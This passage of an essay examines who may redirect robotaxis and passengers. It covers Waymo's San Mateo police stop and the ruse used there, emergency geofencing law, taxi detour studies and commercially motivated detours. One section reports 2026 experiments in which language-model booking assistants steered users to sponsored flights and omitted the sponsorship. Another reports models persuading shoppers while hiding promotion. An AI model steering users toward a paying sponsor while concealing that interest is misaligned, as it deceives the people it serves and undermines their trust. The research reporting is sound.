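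Crash statistics don't measure how well a vehicle judges when to change course. TechSpot cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, though TechSpot notes that differences in driving conditions make the comparison more favorable to Waymo. These rates leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as a car circling a parking lot. They also leave out the closed-lane events behind the November recall, none of which ended in a collision. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found robotaxis reduced many of the risks of human driving but disrupted emergency crews and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

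The public also learns about the two errors in different ways. Federal recalls deal with safety defects, so they reveal cases where a car should have changed course but didn't, like the flood and the construction zones. A pointless trip through a garage is not a safety defect, and it becomes known only if the rider posts about it. Robotaxis therefore look too reluctant to change course when judged by recalls and too erratic when judged by videos. Neither count includes successes, such as a car taking a dry road instead of a flooded one, because people don't film uneventful trips. Operators could produce much better figures from their own logs, which should show where each rider asked to go, where the car stopped and how long it took to get there.

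## Who besides the passenger may redirect the vehicle?

Passengers can also end up somewhere unexpected because someone else redirected the car. The police, the operator's staff, a parent or a lender may each have some claim to decide where a vehicle goes. In these cases the car usually works as intended, and the dispute is about who had the right to give the order.

### Two teenagers in San Mateo

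On July 6, 2026, a Waymo representative called the police in San Mateo, California, to report that two passengers seemed drunk and were shooting out of the car. The representative described a black firearm that recoiled, and said the passengers were passing it back and forth and hiding it from people on the street, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026). Waymo stopped the car in a shopping-centre parking lot and told officers where to find it.

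Petrow-Cohen (2026) reported in *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* that a video shows at least five officers with weapons raised and a police dog approaching the car. The officers found two 15-year-old boys, an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that fires soft, water-absorbing beads. Nobody was hurt. The police released the boys to their parents and left prosecutors to decide on charges.

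Waymo also gave the boys a false reason for the stop, according to police. Police spokesperson Jeanine Luna said the company "used a ruse to tell the passengers, 'Oh the car is having trouble'" so that officers could get into position (Phan, 2026, *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*). Waymo did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether it had told the boys it was pulling the car over (Ding, 2026, *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*).

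Reports conflict on whether the boys could have left. The law firm J&Y Law wrote in a blog post, *Waymo Locks Two Rowdy Teens in Car Until Police Arrive*, that they were locked in. Luna told the Associated Press that they "were not locked in and had every ability to exit the vehicle." The police have an interest in making the stop look lawful, but they were there and the law firm was not, so their statement is the better evidence. It doesn't settle how free the boys were, because someone who believes the car has broken down has a good reason to wait for help.

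### Stopping, calling and lying

Waymo was right to stop the car. As far as its staff could tell, the passengers were endangering people outside who had no say in the matter. Stopping would have been right even if staff had recognised the toy, since Luna says the pellets can be dangerous when fired from a moving vehicle. The boys were also breaking Waymo's rules, which ban weapons, alcohol and, in California, under-18s riding without an adult. But breaking a rule is a weaker reason to end a trip than endangering others, and an operator that acts on it still has to leave a 15-year-old somewhere safe, such as a parking lot in mid-afternoon rather than a freeway shoulder.

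Waymo may have been too slow to stop another car 17 days earlier. According to J&Y Law, several boys, one of them about 10, hung out of a Waymo's windows in rush-hour traffic in Santa Monica. A witness who called Waymo said the company told her it could stop the car. The car then drove on for several more blocks.

Calling the police in San Mateo was also reasonable. Staff who see what looks like a gun recoiling shouldn't have to prove it is real before asking for help. But their description shaped the response. Luna told NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) that police made a high-risk stop because they had received a call about a "firearm". Two boys with a toy then faced drawn weapons, which is dangerous in itself. An operator making such a call should say how clearly it can see the object and whether anyone outside seems to be hurt.

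The call also raised the question of how closely operators watch their passengers. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told NPR that cabin cameras are like a taxi driver watching the rearview mirror. The comparison is only partly fair, because a taxi passenger can see the driver. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University said that being alone in a car "makes you think it's private." Alessandro Acquisti of MIT pointed out that laws on reporting danger already exist, and warned against companies using them as a pretext for collecting data on everyone. One justified emergency call doesn't show that an operator needs to watch every ride.

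Lying to the boys is harder to defend. The argument for it is that if the gun had been real, two drunk, armed people who learned the truth might have run into a shopping centre or prepared for the police. The lie lasted only until officers arrived, and staff could not have explained the real reason for the stop without revealing the plan.

One objection is that Waymo could have withheld the real reason without inventing a false one. A message such as "This trip has ended and support will speak to you shortly" would have been true, though it might have worked less well, since puzzled passengers are more likely to get out. Another objection is that other passengers need to be able to trust fault warnings, because the next one may be about smoke from the battery. The ruse also becomes less effective with publicity, because armed passengers who have read about San Mateo will suspect a trap when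 the car reports trouble. Innocent passengers may wonder if the police are coming for them.

On balance, a false explanation is excusable only if staff have strong evidence of a deadly weapon, the truth or silence would put people at risk, and the operator tells the passengers afterwards what it did. Drinking or a dirty seat would never justify one. The San Mateo case arguably meets the first condition, but it is less clear who decided to deceive the passengers. Luna's wording suggests that Waymo used the ruse and then told the police, whereas Stumpf, in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*, describes the company and the police working together to trick the boys. The police are answerable for deceiving a suspect in ways that a taxi company is not, so the request for a ruse should come from them.

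### What staff can do from a distance

Waymo could send the car into the parking lot without anyone steering it, since a remote assistant can give a vehicle what the California DMV's rules call "revised goals and/or tasks". A new stopping place or destination is naturally read as a revised goal.

Operators tend to stress that remote assistants don't drive the vehicles. Futurism quotes a Waymo representative as saying, "They provide guidance." Senator Ed Markey objected that some of Waymo's assistants work overseas, may have out-of-date information and might not hold US driver's licences. California now requires remote assistants to have a driver's licence and training for each type of request they handle. But a passenger can end up in the wrong place whether an assistant guides the vehicle or drives it, so the distinction matters less to passengers than to crash investigators.

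The same rules require an assistant to be able to immobilise the vehicle and to move it as an emergency official directs. During a traffic stop, the assistant must obey the officer and may not move the vehicle unless the officer says so. The section on remote assistants does not require them to tell the passenger about any of this.

Not everyone who answers a passenger's call can redirect or stop the car. The DMV lists customer support separately from remote assistance, and the agent who spoke to Mike Johns while his car circled a parking lot could do little to stop it. A passenger in trouble needs to talk to someone who can stop the car or who can reach a person with that ability within seconds.

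Strangers can also keep a robotaxi from leaving by standing next to it. Hoodline (2026) describes a stranded passenger named Fulop who could only stay on the phone with support and wait. Waymo had reportedly told riders that it would not command a car to leave while someone was standing nearby. In an earlier case, vandals spray-painted a car with three women trapped inside. The policy protects pedestrians, most of whom mean no harm, but it also lets anyone who does mean harm trap a passenger. A human driver would look for a way to back out slowly. Remote staff should be able to do the same when the way behind is clear, and should call the police without waiting for the passenger to ask.

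### Emergency zones

California also lets emergency services redirect an entire fleet. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, took effect on July 1, 2026. It allows an emergency response official, such as a dispatcher, police officer or firefighter, to send a manufacturer an *emergency geofencing message*. The message identifies a place, which the DMV calls an *avoidance area*, by address, intersection, coordinates or any other usual means. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

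The emergency must be sudden and unexpected and require immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A planned protest would not qualify by itself. Waymo itself imposed the restriction that left Sam Schwartz short of his hotel.

The manufacturer has two minutes to send the instruction, but that limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave. A car at 30 mph covers a mile in two minutes, so the rule suits a house fire or a long siege better than a scene that develops in seconds. Good Morning America reported that a Waymo drove through an intersection in Los Angeles where officers were making a high-risk arrest. The company said the car was nearby for no more than 15 seconds. A message sent as it approached would probably have arrived too late, so cars still have to recognise such scenes themselves, which they sometimes fail to do. TTNews reported that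 in July 2026 federal regulators wrote to driverless-car companies about vehicles that had ignored flares and cones and obstructed ambulances.

The official sets how long an area lasts and can extend it. An earlier draft of the DMV's regulations would have kept each area in place until the requesting agency cleared it. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected for the city that this would take up dispatchers' time, and asked the DMV to use the statute's wording instead. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department made the change. The change also helps passengers, because a forgotten order will now expire instead of cutting off a street indefinitely.

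Neither the statute nor the DMV's definition of an avoidance area addresses what should happen to passengers. The department's reasons for revising the definition concern duration and consistency with the statute. Its April announcement says only that vehicles inside an avoidance area must exit and no more may enter. Operators therefore have to decide for themselves what to do with passengers. The last column below is a suggestion, not a legal requirement.

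| Where the passenger is | Effect of the order | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the area, going elsewhere | The car leaves | Explain the new route |
| Inside, going to an address inside | The car leaves without finishing the trip | Ask officials if the passenger can get out first; otherwise stop just outside |
| Outside, going to an address inside | The car stays out | Offer a drop-off point at the edge, another destination or a ride back |
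| Inside, waiting for a car | No car comes | Tell them at once and suggest a pickup point they can reach |

A passenger in the second row may be desperate to get home because a child is there alone. The passenger can't waive the order, because it also protects fire crews and keeps the street clear for ambulances. The operator can still tell officials about the child, which would probably do more good than letting the car through.

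The person waiting inside the avoidance area is worse off, especially if they are blind or cannot walk far and were relying on the car to escape a fire. The statute may offer a remedy, because it requires a manufacturer's remote staff to be able to move a vehicle as an emergency official directs. An official could presumably send a car in to collect someone. The statute does not specify whether such a direction overrides an avoidance area, and it would be better to settle that before a fire occurs.

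The statute also doesn't say how a manufacturer should check that a message is genuine. A false message could empty a district of robotaxis or keep them from reaching a particular person. Manufacturers have 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages, and they could use that time to agree on a way to confirm who sent a message.

### When someone else arranged the trip

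Sometimes someone other than the passenger chooses the destination. HopSkipDrive arranges rides in which a *ride organizer*, such as a parent, decides where the passenger goes. The company says the passenger may not change the route or the drop-off point "under any circumstances". A driver who receives such a request must call the company's support line before changing anything. Drivers also may not make unauthorised stops, even for fuel or the bathroom.

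This is sensible for an eight-year-old, who might ask to go to a friend's house where nobody is home. It also protects the child from an adult who suggests another destination to the driver. But if the school has closed early and the gate is locked, a driver who follows the booking exactly will leave the child alone on the pavement. The driver, or a driverless car's support staff, should keep the child in the car and call.

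With Waymo's teen accounts in the Phoenix area, the teenager is both the passenger and the requester. The account is linked to a parent, but that alone doesn't settle whether the parent may redirect the car. A parent who learns that the destination is dangerous has a strong claim to change it, but one who redirects a 17-year-old away from a clinic or a friend's house may be doing harm. At a minimum, the teenager should see the change and be able to speak to someone before the car changes course.

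In California, children are not supposed to ride in a Waymo car without an adult. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo in May 2026 for more information about how it prevents this. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) says the company described age requirements for accounts, detection inside the car, and procedures for when it finds an unaccompanied minor. Those procedures matter because ending the ride may enforce the rule but make the child less safe. Usually the car should continue to the stated destination or to a place the parent agrees on, and Waymo can deal with the account later.

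The sender and the recipient of a parcel may both want to redirect it. The CMR, a 1956 United Nations convention on international carriage of goods by road, lets only one of them give the carrier orders at any time, so the driver never has to choose between two instructions. The sender has control at first and can stop the goods, change the place of delivery or name another recipient. Control passes to the recipient once they receive their copy of the consignment note or exercise their right to the goods. The two can also agree that the recipient has control from the start. A delivery robot could follow the same rule, with the app showing who has control. It should also ask for a code before accepting a new address, because redirecting a parcel is an easy way to steal it.

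A lender might claim a car from the person driving it. In a patent application published in 2023, Ford described a vehicle that could respond to missed payments by disabling features such as the air conditioning and then locking the owner out. A self-driving version could take itself to a place where a tow truck could collect it, to the repossession agency, or, if it was worth too little, to a scrapyard. Ford said it had no plans to use the idea.

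The lender has a claim to the car, not its passengers, so a repossession should never begin with someone on board. In the United States, a lender can generally repossess a car without going to court only if it doesn't breach the peace, and an owner who comes out and objects can often stop the process. If an empty car drives itself away at 3 am, the owner has no chance to object that they have already paid. A notice period and a way to dispute the debt would restore some of that protection.

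### Riders who do not wake up

A sleeping passenger can't answer questions or object to a change, so the operator has complete control. Operators have mostly responded by calling 911, although few of the riders in Austin's "sleeper" calls needed a hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, according to TTNews.

Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, had the same problem earlier. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes three calls the company made in a couple of months about riders who turned out to be asleep. SFMTA listed waking sleeping passengers among the jobs that manufacturers should promptly do themselves rather than leave to public services. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told TTNews that a company loses much of its incentive to solve such problems when someone else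 takes responsibility for them.

An operator could send its own staff to knock on the window, but if an attendant takes 20 minutes, the few riders who need a hospital wait 20 minutes longer. Cameras can help identify those riders, though not perfectly, because a rider who has overdosed may still be breathing. The operator should call 911 immediately if it can't see the rider breathing or if it sees another warning sign, such as vomiting. If the rider was chatting ten minutes earlier and is now snoring, it could try to wake them with the speakers, the lights and their phone, and then send an attendant.

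A car with a sleeping rider should normally wait somewhere safe near the drop-off point. Driving to a depot would free the kerb and put staff within reach, but waking up in a locked garage could be frightening, and the rider would be further from home. The emergency dispatcher still decides whether to divert the car to a hospital.

### What the passenger keeps

Whoever redirects the car, the passenger should be told, be able to get out where it is safe, and be able to reach a person who can help. The California Public Utilities Commission already requires part of this. Each operator of a driverless passenger service must explain in a safety plan how passengers can leave the vehicle safely and contact the company during the ride. The company must give them a "timely and complete response", and these measures must also work for disabled passengers. A blind rider, for example, may not be able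 to find a touchscreen button unless something announces where it is.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes an in-car prompt for urgent help and a new tool that lets support staff arrange another Waymo when a trip is interrupted. The tool is particularly useful after a police order or an emergency closure, because the passenger still needs to reach their destination.

The right to get out has some basis in the law of false imprisonment. California defines the offence as the unlawful violation of another person's liberty, and punishes it more severely when it involves violence, menace, fraud or deceit. A passenger who sues would generally have to show that someone intentionally confined them, without consent or legal authority, for an appreciable time, however short.

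Refusing to take a passenger somewhere is not usually confinement. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), an English court held that men who blocked one way across Hammersmith Bridge had not imprisoned a man who could still turn back. But in *Burton v Davies* (1953), a Queensland court found false imprisonment where a driver kept going too fast for a passenger to get out. An operator whose robotaxi won't enter a closed street is therefore much less likely to be liable for false imprisonment than one that keeps the car moving after the passenger has asked to leave. A car on a freeway can reasonably continue to the next safe stopping place, but not to wherever is most convenient for the company.

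San Mateo falls between these cases. The doors were unlocked, which suggests that Waymo did not confine the boys, but the ruse suggests that it meant them to stay. Once officers surrounded the car, the boys were clearly not free to go, but police can lawfully detain people they reasonably suspect of shooting from a vehicle. It is uncertain whether Waymo confined the boys in the few minutes before that, when only a false story kept them in their seats. An operator that wants to avoid the question can leave the doors unlocked and say that the trip is over, without giving a reason.

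## When does a detour serve the company and not the traveller?

A *commercial detour* is a deviation that benefits a driver paid by the mile, an operator, or a shop that wants customers, at the requester's expense. A route that saves the operator electricity and gets the rider there just as quickly doesn't count, because it harms nobody. The definition also excludes Waymo's sending two boys to a parking lot in San Mateo, since the company earned nothing from it.

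### Why taxi rides invite cheating

A visitor whose taxi takes 25 minutes to reach a hotel may never find out whether another road would have taken 18. Economists call this kind of service a *credence good*, meaning that the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge the quality even afterwards. Car repairs and medical treatment are other examples. A taxi driver can exploit the passenger's ignorance by taking a longer road than necessary or by overcharging for the distance driven.

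*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) measured both kinds of cheating in Athens. According to Balafoutas, in *Don't get taken for a ride*, five undercover experimenters took 348 rides on 16 routes, working in groups of three that left the same place for the same destination within minutes of each other. Each carried a hidden GPS logger. One gave the destination in Greek and said nothing more. Another also spoke Greek but added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same thing in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek tariff either.

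Drivers hardly ever took the apparent local on a detour. The two passengers who admitted to not knowing the city got detours about twice as long on average. Speaking English affected the bill, with about 20% of "foreigners" paying more than the correct fare, compared with about 5% of the others. So drivers seem to have matched the method of cheating to what the passenger didn't know. Most drivers, however, took a fair route and charged the right amount.

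*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), the working-paper version, explains why detours were profitable. During the day, the meter charged €0.66 per kilometre, or €0.1775 per minute when the taxi was moving slower than 16 km/h. After fuel costs, a minute of detour at 40 km/h earned the driver about €0.37, while a minute stuck in traffic earned €0.16. Some passengers would prefer to go around a traffic jam, so a long route isn't proof of cheating. But drivers had no honest reason to take longer routes more often with passengers who said they were lost.

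The working paper covers only the first 174 rides, in which passengers wearing suits seemed to do worse than those with backpacks. The full experiment showed no clear effect of income.

Who pays for the ride also matters. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter studied how sellers react when they expect the buyer not to care about the price. Fares rose by about 7% on average when passengers mentioned that someone would reimburse them. A robotaxi ride on a company account is similar, since the passenger has little reason to check the bill and the requester isn't in the car.

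An Athens driver had to judge a passenger from a sentence or two. A ride-hailing operator may know a rider's billing address, how many trips they have taken in the city and whether they have ever complained, so one that wanted to cheat could pick its victims much more accurately.

### Taxis and Ubers in New York

To detect drivers who cheat by taking long routes, researchers need a route for comparison, but the best route at a given time is hard to reconstruct later. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2018) avoids this problem by pairing New York taxi trips with UberX trips that started on the same street, in the same direction and within 15 minutes of each other, and ended at matching places. Both drivers in a pair faced the same traffic and closures, so they had the same best route, and the study didn't need to identify it. The method produced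 95,357 pairs from the first half of 2016, and it could also help audit a robotaxi fleet.

On short trips within Manhattan, taxis took slightly shorter routes than Ubers. On airport trips with a metered fare, taxi routes were 7.4% longer relative to Uber's, or 8% in a later version of the study. The gap grew by one to two percentage points when the passenger was from outside the city. Liu and colleagues had no data on where taxi passengers lived, so they inferred this from the matched Uber rider's home. On trips between Manhattan and JFK airport, where taxis charged a flat $52, the difference disappeared.

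The flat-fare result is strong evidence that the drivers were responding to money. If taxi drivers had taken long routes because they lacked satellite navigation, we would expect them to have done so on the way to JFK too. They weren't avoiding tolls for passengers either, since taxis used toll roads more often than Ubers did. Drivers with more experience of the trip between Midtown and LaGuardia airport took longer routes on it, the opposite of what we would expect if they were getting lost.

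Liu and colleagues describe the driver's choice with a small model. Let *x* be the length of the detour as a fraction of the best route's distance *d*. The driver keeps adding distance until

*s* · *d*(*m* + *γt*) = *f*′(*x*) + *q* · *e* · *γd*

The left side is what the driver earns from a slightly longer detour, where *m* is the fare per mile, *t* is the fare per minute, *γ* is the minutes each mile takes, and *s* is the surge multiplier, which raises Uber fares when demand is high. The right side is what the driver loses. *f*′(*x*) is the extra risk of a penalty, such as a bad rating or a refund, and the last term is the income lost by reaching the next passenger later (*q* is the chance of finding one, and *e* is what that trip would earn per minute). With a flat fare, *m* and *t* are zero, so a detour only loses the driver money.

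The model also predicts that Uber drivers might cheat when surge pricing is high enough, and they did so on airport trips. When surge pricing doubled the fare, Uber drivers took longer routes, which narrowed the gap between taxis and Ubers by two to three percentage points. Ratings and a map on the passenger's phone therefore reduced cheating but did not remove the motive for it.

By the study's estimates, the average metered airport passenger lost about half a minute and $2, which hardly anyone would notice. Across 18,000 such trips a day, the losses came to 150 hours and $37,800. Uber supplied data for the study and employed one of its three authors, so the favourable comparison of Uber with taxis deserves some caution, but the flat-fare result doesn't depend on Uber being better.

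The monitoring also hurt the ratings of drivers who took shorter routes. Among Uber trips shorter than the matched taxi trip, the shorter the trip, the less likely the driver was to get a high rating. Liu and colleagues suggest that passengers distrusted any departure from the route on the screen, even one that saved distance. An operator that penalised every deviation from the displayed route would likewise make its software less likely to take good shortcuts.

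Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, found that some New York taxi drivers almost always took detours, while the rest almost never did. Liu and colleagues followed 1,892 taxi drivers who had switched to Uber. These drivers had taken detours in their taxis but showed little sign of continuing at Uber, so the habit seems to last only while the incentives stay the same.

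The cars in a robotaxi fleet usually share the same software, so a rule that adds half a minute to each ride would apply to the whole fleet at once. A passenger couldn't avoid it by getting a different car in the fleet. Shared software also makes the problem easier to fix, because the operator can correct one program instead of thousands of drivers.

### What a fixed price leaves

Waymo bases its price on the most direct route, though particular programmes and promotions may have their own rules. Its riders are therefore much like taxi passengers paying the flat fare to JFK. A longer route earns Waymo nothing extra and delays the car's next passenger, so the company normally has good reason to finish the trip quickly.

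An operator may also choose a detour that saves it money but takes the rider longer. Avoiding a difficult junction may mean fewer calls to remote assistants, avoiding a potholed street reduces wear on the tyres and sensors, and a slower road may use less electricity and postpone a trip to the charger. The rider may also benefit, since a difficult junction can be dangerous, so it helps to separate the safety reason from the financial one. If a junction is too risky for the car at rush hour, avoiding it is a safety deviation. If the car can cross it safely but would often need help from staff, the detour is partly for the company's convenience, and the arrival time shown at booking should include it.

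Fleet positioning affects the drop-off point more than the route, because the car ends up at the same address whichever road it takes. An operator might prefer to stop on the side of the street that faces the next pickup and leave the rider to cross.

A fixed fare also lets a robotaxi operator save money by stopping short of the destination. According to the 2011 paper on Athens, failing to reach the requested destination is hardly an issue with metered taxis, whose drivers earn more by driving further. Suppose that dropping riders off 200 metres early avoids a two-minute loop through one-way streets. Over 10,000 trips, the operator gains 333 hours of car time, while each rider has to walk the last 200 metres. A rule against needlessly long routes wouldn't prevent this, so the fare should cover delivery to a particular spot, with the rider free to accept an earlier drop-off.

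### Paying for the destination

A fixed fare also doesn't stop an operator from profiting from detours that third parties pay for. Suppose a minute of a robotaxi's time is worth 50 cents to its operator, and a shop pays the operator $5 for each visit. A four-minute detour to the shop costs the operator $2 and earns it $5, even though the rider's fare hasn't changed.

Payment can influence a trip before it begins. Apple announced in March 2026 that businesses in the United States and Canada would be able to advertise in Apple Maps, which *Ads are coming to Apple Maps in the US and Canada* (Bradley C, 2026) described as a platform that maintains strict user privacy. The first ads appeared in late August, and *They’re heeere; ads are now appearing in Apple Maps* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Apple planned to show more over the following weeks. Sponsored listings appear in both search results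 and Suggested Places, according to *Apple Starts Rolling Out Ads in Apple Maps* (iClarified, 2026).

A sponsored listing leaves the person to choose where to go, so it isn't a deviation. Someone who searches for "pharmacy" can compare the paid result with the others. An ad comes closer to interference when the person has searched for a particular pharmacy and the ad is for its rival, because they have already chosen. If the app then guided them to the rival, that would be a deviation, and a commercial one unless they had agreed to it.

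Companies have gone further in patent filings, though a patent doesn't mean that a company will build the product. In 2014 Google obtained a US patent on offering people a free or discounted ride to an advertiser's premises, with software comparing the cost of the ride with the likely profit from the customer. A Ford patent application published in 2024 describes choosing in-car ads using the car's destination and conversations in the cabin. An ad on a cabin screen is a smaller imposition than a paid detour, since the passenger can ignore it and it doesn't delay the trip.

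A free ride to a shop can be a good deal for a traveller who wants to go there. It becomes a problem if the advertiser pays only for the outward trip and the traveller finds out only after arriving, or if the offer replaces the ride the traveller asked for.

### Assistants with a sponsor

An assistant that talks to the rider can promote a sponsor more effectively than a pin on a map can. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models would promote sponsors, but most used flights and shopping, and none involved a moving vehicle.

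*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer.

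In Wu and colleagues' next test, the user asked to book with a named airline that wasn't a sponsor, which is closer to stating a destination. Every model brought up a sponsor's flight at least some of the time, GPT-5.1 in 88% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. When they did, the models left out the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and the price in 21%. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the least likely to recommend the sponsor in the first test, left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so the models misled users mainly by omission.

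Mentioning an alternative destination is much less serious than booking it. A rider who names one pharmacy and hears about another loses a few seconds and might be glad of the information. Failing to disclose the company's interest in the suggestion is the more serious fault, because the rider will probably take it as impartial advice.

Many models recommended the sponsor less often when told to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. The developers have since released newer models, which may do better or worse, so an operator would have to test the one it uses.

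*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the two OpenAI models, the same request reduced the rate from 53.0% to zero. The paper also found that small technical choices, such as how much text the grading model could produce, shifted some results by tens of percentage points, so the exact rates are less trustworthy than the size of the drop.

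Few riders would know to ask for a table, but an operator could show one anyway. For the pharmacy, the table would need only each shop's name, arrival time, closing time and any payment to the operator, but it would have to include the shops that pay nothing. The models in these tests were given both flights, whereas a real assistant could leave out the better option.

Those experiments measured what models recommend, while *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to keep, using either a search page or a chat with one of five language models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

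| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

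Placing sponsored books at the front of the list had little effect, but when a model argued for them, people chose them at nearly three times the rate seen on the search page. The warning and label reduced that rate by less than six percentage points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups gave up their book for a dollar after first choosing to keep it.

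The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were no worse than the others on average, and some people may have discovered a book they liked. A pharmacy six minutes further away is measurably worse. Riders might resist the sales talk more if they could see the difference in minutes, but they have less time to think than someone choosing a book at home.

A sponsor can also benefit from the questions an assistant asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping agent asked about features on which the sponsored product was strong. A component that didn't know who the sponsor was then made the final recommendation, faithfully following the user's answers. The user could still end up with a worse product, because the agent had never asked about the feature that mattered more to them. The study used synthetic shoppers, so it shows that the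 method can work but not how often it would mislead real people.

The wording of a question can favour a sponsor, which complicates the earlier conclusion that an agent in doubt should usually ask. If the sponsor has the only pharmacy with a car park, "Would you like a pharmacy with parking?" steers the rider there, even though a rider being dropped off by a robotaxi doesn't need parking. "Do you still want to go to the closed pharmacy, or to one that's open?" is less likely to favour the sponsor.

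### What developers promise

AI developers also need revenue. Maier and colleagues note that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning from them at a rate of about $100 million a year. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), better assistance makes advertising more valuable, but users also lose more when ads interfere with the help they get. Senator Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors, which could matter for teenagers who ride alone.

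OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise its models' responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the hidden instructions given to a model before a conversation, to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This promise doesn't cover a robotaxi company that builds an assistant on OpenAI's models, because that company writes its own instructions. In another announcement, OpenAI says that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda", but describes most of the Model Spec as guidelines that developers and users can override. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

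*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, and that success as central to the company's mission. But Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful out of care for people, and not to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. Businesses that deploy Claude may make reasonable product decisions without explaining them, but may not turn it against the users it serves. Promoting a clearly labelled sponsor could count as a reasonable product decision. Hiding the sponsor's payment, or taking the rider there without asking, would be hard to defend under the same rules.

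These documents guide the model, but the operator controls the rest of the system. If an advertising program removes non-sponsors from the list of pharmacies before the assistant receives it, even an honest assistant will recommend a sponsor.

### Detours the rider agreed to

Some deviations save the company money and are still fair because the rider accepted them. In a pooled ride, several passengers share a car and usually pay less, knowing that the car may detour for the others. Uber's *Suggested Drop-Offs for Smarter POOL Trips* describes a pilot in which the software looked for a better drop-off point as the car approached a rider's destination. If it found one, the app showed how much time the rider would save by getting out there and walking. The drop-off changed only if the rider tapped to accept it.

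Uber, the driver and the other passengers all benefit from shorter trips. But the rider sees the offer of a different drop-off in time to judge it and keeps the original one by doing nothing, so someone with a heavy suitcase can ignore the offer. Agreeing to share a car doesn't mean agreeing to every detour, though. A rider who was told to expect five extra minutes and gets 25 has a fair complaint, even if there was a good reason for each stop.

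Fuel-saving routes are more disputed. In 2021 Google Maps in the United States began defaulting to the route with the lowest estimated emissions when arrival times were about the same. Drivers can turn the setting off. Defenders can say that it saves drivers money, reduces pollution and takes hardly any longer, and that few people would find the option if they had to turn it on in a menu. Critics can reply that most people never change a default, so the company has in effect decided how to weigh the driver's time against the climate. A small delay also matters more to some drivers, such as a courier with 80 stops, than to someone driving to the beach.

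Defaulting to the energy-saving route is reasonable in a private car if the delay is small and the app also shows the faster route and saves a driver's preference for speed. The default is harder to justify in a robotaxi with a fixed fare, because the operator keeps the money saved on energy while the passenger loses the extra minute. The environmental benefit is still real, but an operator that cites it should be willing to offer passengers a choice of route or a share of the saving.

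### The paying pharmacy

In the pharmacy case, the rider has asked for a shop that closed at 21:30, and a rival along the way pays the operator for visits. If the rival is open, a useful test is whether the agent would still propose stopping there without the payment.

Suppose that, compared with driving to the closed shop first, going to the rival saves the rider 14 minutes and going to the third pharmacy, which pays the company nothing, saves 20. If the operator's software values a rider's minute at 50 cents, it counts choosing the rival over the third pharmacy as a $3 loss to the rider and a $5 gain to the company, so the car proposes the rival. Without the payment, it would propose the third pharmacy. The proposal therefore fails the test, even though the rival is still better for the rider than the closed shop.

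If the rival pharmacy is the quickest one open, proposing it serves the rider. The agent should still mention the payment, because the rider can't see how it compared the pharmacies. If the pharmacy the rider requested is open, the agent would have no reason to propose another unless somebody paid.

Applying the test means removing the payment from every stage, including the list of shops, the questions the agent asks and the final ranking. A model trained on past trips where riders accepted paid suggestions could also have learned to favour sponsors, and it would keep doing so after the payments stopped.

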